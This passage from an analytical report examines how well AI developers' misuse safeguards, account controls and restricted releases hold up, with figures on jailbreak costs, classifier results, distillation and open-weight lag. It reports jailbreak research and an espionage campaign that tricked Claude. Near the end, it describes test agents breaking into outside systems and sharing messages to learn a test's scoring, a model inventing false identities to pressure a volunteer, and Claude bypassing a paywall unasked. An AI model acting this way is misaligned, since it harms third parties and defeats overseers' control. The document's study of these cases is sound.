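| Persistent amateur | Make each replacement account a nuisance | Stop copied tricks on the best-guarded models, but not on the weakest | Fairly effective, because repeated failures are conspicuous |
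| Criminal group | Weak where it can buy or steal an account | Slow it down or send it to another model | End an operation, but the group can come back |
| State | Weak, since it can use front companies and insiders | Slow it down, but its experts may get through | May expose a campaign, often after the damage |

Classifiers assess the text they are given, but the harm often happens elsewhere, and better engineering won't entirely remove this limit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to buy European goods with military uses through third countries. He asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request was ordinary by itself. In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, through which it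 talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio had advertised the service as fully human, and nobody could have detected the fraud from a single conversation.

Fine-tuning erodes refusals in downloaded models, and it can do the same to a hosted model if the developer lets customers fine-tune it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, lists fine-tuning access among the kinds of access that may introduce hard-to-fix weaknesses. A separate classifier can still check the altered model's answers, so a developer that offers fine-tuning has good reason not to rely on refusals alone.

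### How much effort a bypass takes

The institute's staff have produced the best public measurements of safeguards by posing as attackers, with the developers' cooperation. They look for a universal jailbreak, a bypass that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and found one for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

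Getting past the controls has become much harder, at least for some models. In one test of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a weakness that was already public. In another, on a model released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and had to develop a new method. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. But this compares only two models, in one of the subjects that developers guard most heavily, so it is better evidence of what a developer can achieve than of progress across the industry.

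Other subjects had much weaker protection. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, put the time needed to bypass safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models answered some harmful requests without any bypass. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. According to the institute, the amount of work the developer had put into its defences mattered most.

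Testers repeatedly bypassed safeguards in 2026. They took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was effective. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 system card that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch.

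*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI, an American non-profit, broke known jailbreaks into their building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. The estimates assume an attacker with the same software. xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every subject tested, and $24 for cybersecurity alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

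FAR.AI and the British institute imitated different attackers, which is why their results for GPT-5.6 look contradictory. FAR.AI used software that recombines known tricks, a fair stand-in for a persistent amateur with some money. The institute used experts who can invent new tricks, as a state's experts could. So the best safeguards probably stop the amateur now, while an expert with a few hours or days still has a good chance of getting past them. FAR.AI calls its own prices optimistic, because for some models a skilled tester found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the basic method did.

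An attacker who fails with one model can also try another. FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole system therefore depends on the most weakly guarded frontier models that attackers can reach. Anthropic reports that employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. It says they then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A strong filter on one model can therefore deny attackers only what that model does better than the best poorly guarded alternative.

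### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one defence, which it calls constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not the production of the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from these rules.

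The prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An improved version cut the success rate of attempted jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. When the company offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

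*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the second generation of Anthropic's classifiers. The first system judged the user's input and the model's output separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. A classifier that reads the whole exchange more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers, but it needed 50% more computing power. To save money, Anthropic put a cheap probe in front of it. Claude Opus 5 has the same two-stage arrangement.

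Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break the complete system and found one serious flaw but no universal jailbreak. The system adds about 1% to computing costs. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

This is a big improvement on every measure, but one success in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean a real attacker faces those odds. The testers averaged about 116 attempts an hour, so many attempts must have been automated or slight variations on one another. A skilled team that learns from its failures would presumably do better per attempt. The testing was also Anthropic's own, and its researchers acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust.

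Bypassing a filter sometimes makes a model's answers less accurate. Anthropic found that some bypasses cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74% to as little as 32%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. An attacker who needs reliable laboratory instructions would find such a model of little use. Other bypasses did less damage, and the British institute's universal jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy.

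The same numbers may not apply to cybersecurity. Anthropic developed these classifiers mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few honest users need help with, whereas honest programmers often ask about software flaws. FAR.AI also ran its test of Fable 5 before Anthropic loosened the filters in versions 5.1 and 5.2. Outside groups, including the British institute, tested the model underlying 5.2 before its release, but Help Net Security attributes the claim that its safeguards are as robust as before to Anthropic alone.

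### The price of an identity

Attackers can usually try more than once. How many times depends on how quickly the developer closes their accounts and how easily they can open new ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt at a bypass succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, and that after each failure the developer closes the account with probability q = 20%. The attacker keeps using an account until he succeeds or loses it. The chance that he succeeds first is

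p / (p + (1 − p) × q) = 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.2) ≈ 2.5%.

An attacker who gets about five attempts from each account has a 2.45% chance of getting past the controls with any one account, so he needs about 41 accounts on average (1 divided by 0.0245). With only ten accounts, he would still succeed about 22% of the time.

If a new account requires only an email address and a payment card, and he can get both for $5, the attack costs him about $200. If it requires a convincing passport, a live selfie and a hardware key, and a criminal supplier charges $500 for the set, the same attack costs about $20,000. When p is small, the average cost is roughly

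price of an identity × q / p.

Doubling the price of an identity therefore raises the cost of an attack about as much as halving the attacker's success rate. A developer that can't improve its classifier can still make attacks more expensive by checking identities, and even an excellent classifier protects much less if new accounts are nearly free. The developer could also double the cost by closing accounts twice as readily, but it would ban many more honest customers, because nearly all flagged users are innocent.

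The calculation assumes, often wrongly, that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Suppose one attacker in 20 has a method that works 10% of the time, and the other 19 have methods that never work. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but the 19 will fail however many accounts they use, while the twentieth needs about three. Attackers also learn from failures. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it or sell it, so the 41 accounts used to find it may lead to thousands of harmful answers.

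Other connections between attempts help the developer. If 41 accounts share a payment method or a network, one suspicious account can lead the developer to the other 40. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. Doing so would make many accounts fail together. The developer can also repair a weakness once it notices that an attempt has succeeded, so the attacker has to start again.

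### Resellers and stolen keys

Real attackers seem to get accounts easily. Resellers open them in bulk with false identities or stolen payment details, then sell access to people the developer excludes. Anthropic has accused several Chinese AI companies of using such accounts for distillation. It attributes a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to Moonshot and a campaign using 273 to Zhipu.

By Anthropic's figures, Moonshot's network sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or about 56 per account. Zhipu's campaign processed about 770,000 exchanges in the same length of time, or about 2,800 per account. These accounts lasted much longer than the roughly five attempts in the example above, presumably because most of the requests looked like ordinary technical work. Closing accounts didn't necessarily end a campaign, either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked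 to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with all of these companies.

Country restrictions have similar limits, because people planning misuse are less likely to respect them. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but it found three Iranian state-aligned propaganda operations that had disguised their location and registered with foreign phone numbers.

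A stolen API key is even more useful to an attacker than a false identity, because the developer has already approved the key's owner. The attacker's requests mix with the customer's, and the customer pays for them. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. Anthropic, which believes he worked alone, tracked 42 targets and found that he had broken into at least 14.

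In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an API key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The seven-day limit on new API keys in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would have cut this to one week, unless the criminals could also steal the replacement key. Anthropic says that in all these cases the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

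Stricter identity checks would make accounts more expensive but wouldn't stop a well-organised group. Another group in the same report was already mass-producing verified accounts on trading and shopping platforms, which have their own identity checks.

### What detection achieved

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that had got past both its country restrictions and Claude's refusals. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, according to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group tricked Claude into helping it try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work independently, according to a summary by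 the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Anthropic's controls exposed the attack but did not prevent it, and some of the break-ins succeeded. Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* quotes Anthropic as saying that the attackers got access to "confirmed high-value targets", including major technology companies. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with the authorities and added new classifiers.

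People with far fewer resources have also got past the controls. Anthropic's earlier threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware he had made with Claude. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had been used to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise AI systems to carry out an operation, rather than for their technical skill.

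If that is right, the gap between what an amateur and a criminal group can do is narrowing, and a developer can no longer assume that a lone user with modest skills who gets past the filters will do only limited harm.

Monitoring works best when the developer detects an operation before its victims do. Anthropic removed a French advertising agency's account that had supplied about 70 fake news websites in some 20 languages. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles, but most of those Anthropic identified had hardly any real readers. Claude also refused some requests from propagandists, who often settled for a milder version and continued.

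Anthropic missed other operations until outsiders found them. It began investigating a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside researchers, and by then the station was broadcasting the material every day. Nobody knows how many operations Anthropic has missed altogether. The September report covers only the cases Anthropic considered most notable, so it can't show what share of misuse the company catches.

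The biology cases show how a filter can help even when it doesn't stop a user permanently. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in excluded countries covert access to Claude through a zero-retention service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later began sending the platform's biology requests to more permissive models.

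In a second case, a researcher in an excluded region spent weeks using Claude for work on bird flu. The classifiers kept him off the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones he used had given him mostly clerical help. That looks like a success for the classifiers, though this depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how useful the help was. Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

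The classifier did little to impede two more cases, which involved toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Research on a new toxin can raise the same scientific questions whether the goal is a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through vetted programmes, where it can consider the customer's identity and institution.

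### Reaching a restricted model

Anthropic's September report gives some support to this conclusion. The company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos in the eight months covered, and no attempts to distil Mythos. But few organisations had access to Mythos, and most of them had it for only part of that time. Vetted accounts also had fewer filters that could have flagged misuse.

Criminals are trying to access restricted models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, and its stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model. It stole API keys from at least one company but never reached the model.

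Another group had already gained access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a few members of a private online chat group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to The Next Web. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. One member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in, according to Fortune's account of the same reporting. The group had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

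These people apparently wanted to try out an unreleased model, and didn't have a state's resources or a criminal motive. They didn't have to pass the vetting. A developer that restricts a model to approved organisations still has to trust everyone who works at those organisations and at its own suppliers.

That risk grows as more people get access. Suppose 100 organisations have 50 authorised users each, and one user in 10,000 would pass on or abuse his access in a given year. If users act independently, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 does so that year is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. With ten organisations, it is about 5%. Hardware keys and company-controlled devices do little to stop an authorised user from misusing his own login.

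## How much time restriction buys

Controls that only delay attackers are still useful if defenders can do enough with the delay. The defenders' window is the time they have:

window = date a comparable unrestricted model appears − date defenders got access

Suppose a bank gets access to a restricted model on 1 March, and on 1 September a company publishes the weights of an equally capable one. The bank has a head start of 184 days over attackers. A hospital admitted on 1 August has 31 days. A hospital that never gets access has no head start of its own, although it benefits when a supplier repairs the software it runs. The head start can end sooner if an attacker can get past a public model's filters, because that attacker doesn't have to wait for a downloadable model.

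### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that many others rely on. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

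About 50 organisations first got access through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June. In its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that for most of its partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a filtered public model of the same class, on 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement. The US government soon had access suspended for a time. Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. It used deliberately strict filters, so it had solved only part of the problem. On 6 October it opened the newer Mythos 5.1 to security workers who qualified for one of three tiers.

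### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

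The totals were much larger by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found about 5,500 more. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches. Anthropic thought the true number of flaws was at least five times higher.

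Six months into the programme, the patches amount to about 7% of the flaws counted. This probably understates the progress, because one patch can fix several flaws and many of the unrepaired ones are minor, but the share repaired is still small.

Anthropic publishes more detail about its scans of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for all its models together:

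| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without that check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The model finds flaws easily, but people do most of the remaining work. A security firm has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand the report and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. Users then have to install the repair, a step the table doesn't measure. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

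Even if the outside firms did all their checking in the seven months after April, they would need about two and a half more years at that pace to get through the roughly 28,000 findings that nobody has checked or reported. Anthropic could pay for more checking, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. But more checking would mean more reports for the same maintainers.

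Companies that repair their own code do much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to persuade a stranger that the flaws were real, and they could assign paid staff to fix them.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and marked 15 more as fixed. The ledger probably misses some repairs, since Anthropic itself counts 629 and Garrity traced 442 published flaws to the company's work. His figures still support the conclusion that repairs are falling further behind.

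Garrity also doubts that all the findings matter. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The security firms confirmed a much higher share, 94.2% of checked findings. The two results are hard to compare, because curl is one project, the free service sends findings without human review, and a maintainer may decide that a real bug poses no security risk.

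Only two of the 442 published flaws are known to have helped real attackers. One was in Ghost, a publishing system for websites. The count alone doesn't show whether the head start let maintainers fix the flaws in time or whether most of the flaws were never much use to criminals.

### How long a flaw stays secret

A defender's head start on a flaw ends when somebody else finds it. The ledger listed two findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 by November. Garrity takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first, though some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic recorded twice.

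Anthropic now also expects others to rediscover the flaws it finds. It used to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will also publish serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline, after giving their maintainers 30 more days. Maintainers can get longer for flaws in critical infrastructure software and internet protocols.

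This policy makes sense only if secrecy stops protecting people after about a month. If attackers could not have found a flaw on their own, publishing it before a patch exists makes users less safe. Some evidence supports Anthropic's view. Help Net Security reports that in an unnamed security firm's tests, the other frontier models all missed the same one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Each of the remaining bugs was therefore found by at least one other model. However, most of those models have filters, and attackers haven't necessarily found every bug that one of the models can find.

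### How far behind open-weight models are

The time gained by restricting access also depends on how quickly somebody publishes comparable weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models released since January trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of three months.

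Epoch's scores can be used to estimate roughly how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Kimi K2.6's score is uncertain, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the lower end, it would trail GPT-5, which was already more than eight months old.

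A lag calculated this way measures the age of the closed models that an open model has just matched, not how long open models will need to match the newest closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, using a different index. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by June Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. If progress is steady, the old lag is a reasonable forecast, but it may be too short after an unusually large jump.

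The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. For cyberattacks, the most careful public study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It found that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months in AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025.

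The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In the second, models had to attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

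AISI considered the network test weaker evidence because it had few such networks to test on. The networks also lacked the human defenders and alarms of a well-protected company, so a model might do worse in a real attack. On the other hand, an attacker would try to get the most out of the open-weight models, and AISI made no special effort to do so. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

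### When the window for Mythos Preview closed

If a downloadable equal to Mythos Preview followed four to seven months after 7 April, it would have appeared between 7 August and 7 November. The window would then depend on when each group got in:

| Defenders | Window if the lag was four months | Window if the lag was seven months |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners (7 April) | 122 days | 214 days |
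| Second group of partners (2 June) | 66 days | 158 days |
| Users of the filtered public model (9 June) | 59 days | 151 days |
| Security workers admitted on 6 October | None; 60 days too late | 32 days |

Britain's AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. Kimi K3 was the first good candidate to do so. Moonshot, the Chinese company that made it, had promised to release its weights at the end of July. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest stages. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

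By 16 October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Its score matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, which was between mid-March and mid-April if counted from 16 October. GLM-5.3 was already out by 16 October, so the matching date is earlier if Epoch counted from the model's release. A few weeks matter a lot here, because a model that matches the frontier of late March matches only the models that Mythos Preview overtook.

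The first partners therefore probably had at least six months before anybody could download an equally capable model. This estimate is rough because Epoch compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier in general, not with Mythos Preview. It is also longer than the average lags from May and July suggested. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months (between December 2026 and June 2027).

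Attackers who can bypass safeguards may have had to wait much less than six months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. British testers bypassed GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. If GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the restriction may have delayed a skilled team by a few weeks, or longer if OpenAI's later changes to the safeguards worked. Six months is a better estimate for criminals who rely on someone else to remove the safeguards from their tools.

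### Cheaper training

Rivals can close the gap without copying anybody. Researchers publish better training methods, chips improve, and each developer learns from what others have shown to be possible. By Epoch's estimates, Anthropic used about 3.3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. Ten months later, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-4.7 scored slightly higher on the Epoch index with less than a seventh as much training computation, about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

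Restricting access doesn't slow this kind of progress, and announcing what a restricted model can do may speed it up by showing rivals what to aim for. Limits on chips or training would slow it, but those are not limits on release. But the comparison between the two models doesn't prove that Zhipu made its progress independently, because training on another model's answers also saves computing power.

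### Distillation

In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers, which can include worked solutions to hard problems that would take experts a long time to write. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says distillation happens "at industrial scale" and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It based the attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. In September it accused Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba of using similar networks of accounts.

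Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. The companies plausibly trained on Claude's outputs, because the method is cheap and Anthropic doesn't sell to China. But resellers also supply ordinary customers in China who just want to use Claude, so some requests from a suspicious network may not be for collecting training data.

Even if every accusation is true, distillation may explain only part of the progress. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, almost 500 times as many. The copied answers are much more useful per token than ordinary web pages, because a model can learn from them how to work through a problem, but a company that distils Claude still has to train a strong model of its own first.

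Distillation may also produce models that do better on common tests than on the hardest work. The Decoder suggested that this might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on difficult exploits. Filters would contribute to this gap, because a distiller can't copy answers that the public model refuses to give, and Anthropic found no attempts to distil Mythos itself. Restricting the most dangerous skills may therefore delay rivals in those skills, even while they catch up in general programming.

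Anthropic claims that the protections in Fable 5.2 reduced the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If the claim is right, a campaign like Zhipu's, which processed about 770,000 exchanges in ten days, would collect between 7,700 and 77,000 in the same time. Zhipu would need 100 to 1,000 days to collect the original amount, or 10 to 100 times as many accounts. Anthropic also stops customers from editing Claude's earlier reasoning in a conversation, which distillers had done to extract more of it.

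That would be a serious obstacle, but the figure comes from Anthropic and covers only Claude. Distillers can use another company's model, as Zhipu's staff reportedly did when Fable's safeguards frustrated them. If distillation drives open-weight progress and other developers adopt similar protections, the lag should lengthen in 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months, cheaper training is probably a more important cause of that progress than distillation.

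### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the model without its filters and without having to train anything. For that thief, the defenders' window closes on the day of the theft. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described five levels of security against this in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level should probably stop a stronger kind of attacker:

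1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy targets.
3. Organised criminal groups and insiders.
4. The routine operations of the most capable state agencies.
5. Those agencies' highest-priority operations, with large budgets and years of preparation.

Part of the defence against theft is to make the file of weights slow to move. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes. A thief could send that out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to ten megabits per second, the transfer would take seven and a half days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing.

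Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, when it strengthened security for Claude Opus 4. It aimed to stop most criminal groups, but explicitly not state programmes that specifically target the company. That corresponds very roughly to RAND's third level. RAND thought protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment.

The Russian-speaking criminals who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model got only API keys. A state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet and use the model for its own spying. Defenders would still have time to prepare before everybody else got access, but they wouldn't know that their most dangerous opponent already had it.

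### Where a delay does lasting good

Delay is most useful when defenders can permanently remove the weakness, as they can in Firefox. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". An attacker who later gets an equivalent of Mythos Preview will find many of the easy flaws gone. But Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as its predecessor in Mozilla's scans, so even Firefox still had many flaws that a stronger model could find.

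The value of the extra time depends largely on who has to install the repair. A browser can update itself within days, while a power station may run the same control software for decades because stopping the plant to install a patch is expensive. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites a joint report by three security organisations, which concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. An operator that can't patch would do better to use the time to disconnect old equipment from the internet and practise restoring it.

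Many biological dangers have no comparable fix. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models outperformed experts with doctorates at planning laboratory procedures and at working out why experiments had failed. If a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, defenders can't correct the weakness in the human body that the virus exploits. They can develop vaccines, but that takes months even when the virus is known, and nobody can vaccinate people against every virus that someone might design.

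Delay still postpones the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted access to a model adds a 1% risk of a catastrophe each year, which adds up to 10% over ten years. Delaying access by six months reduces this to 9.5%. If governments also use those months to prepare, and halve the yearly risk from then on, the total falls to 4.75%, with almost all of the reduction coming from the preparation.

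In biology, most of the preparation that Toner recommends, such as screening DNA orders, would probably take longer than six months. How much time there is remains unclear, because the British institute's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyberattacks, and the institute warned against applying it to other abilities.

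## Whether holding back a release limits the risks of development

By the time someone outside the company gets access to a model and the defenders' window opens, the developer has usually spent weeks testing the model and may already be using it to build the next one. Advocates of limits on training think the worst risks now arise in those weeks, when there are no customers to restrict. Restricting release helps with at most the last of three things that Amodei says determine whether a company loses control of a model: how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what is happening inside it, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

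### Four risks that need no customer

AI companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can use them. The standard account of the risks this creates is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) by Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found almost no rules for this stage and was particularly worried about two outcomes. A company might use a misaligned system for AI research and lose control of the system, or a company might become enormously powerful without outsiders noticing as its AI did more and more of its research.

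Restricting who can use a model does not prevent accidents while the developer is training or testing it, or theft of its weights, which a thief could use as soon as training ends. Withholding a model may even make theft more tempting, since a spy agency has little reason to steal a model it can pay to use.

### Accidents during testing

The best-known accident of 2026 happened during a test of hacking skill, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the model repository Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

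METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

On 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced that attack, agents in another hacking test got unauthorised access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to an OpenAI report linked in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum posts.

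Anthropic had similar accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Such accidents can happen whenever a developer gives a capable model a hacking task and misjudges what the model can reach. The model doesn't have to be new or secret, since Opus 4.7 was already on sale to the public.

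Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to summaries of two further cases. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real volunteer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. The other case occurred during ordinary internal work at Anthropic. While helping with a statistics project, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. According to Anthropic, it did not access individual voters' records.

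None of this involved a customer's account, so identity checks or withholding the models from the public would have made no difference. Better isolation and monitoring might have helped. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and found weaknesses in the version in use until 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

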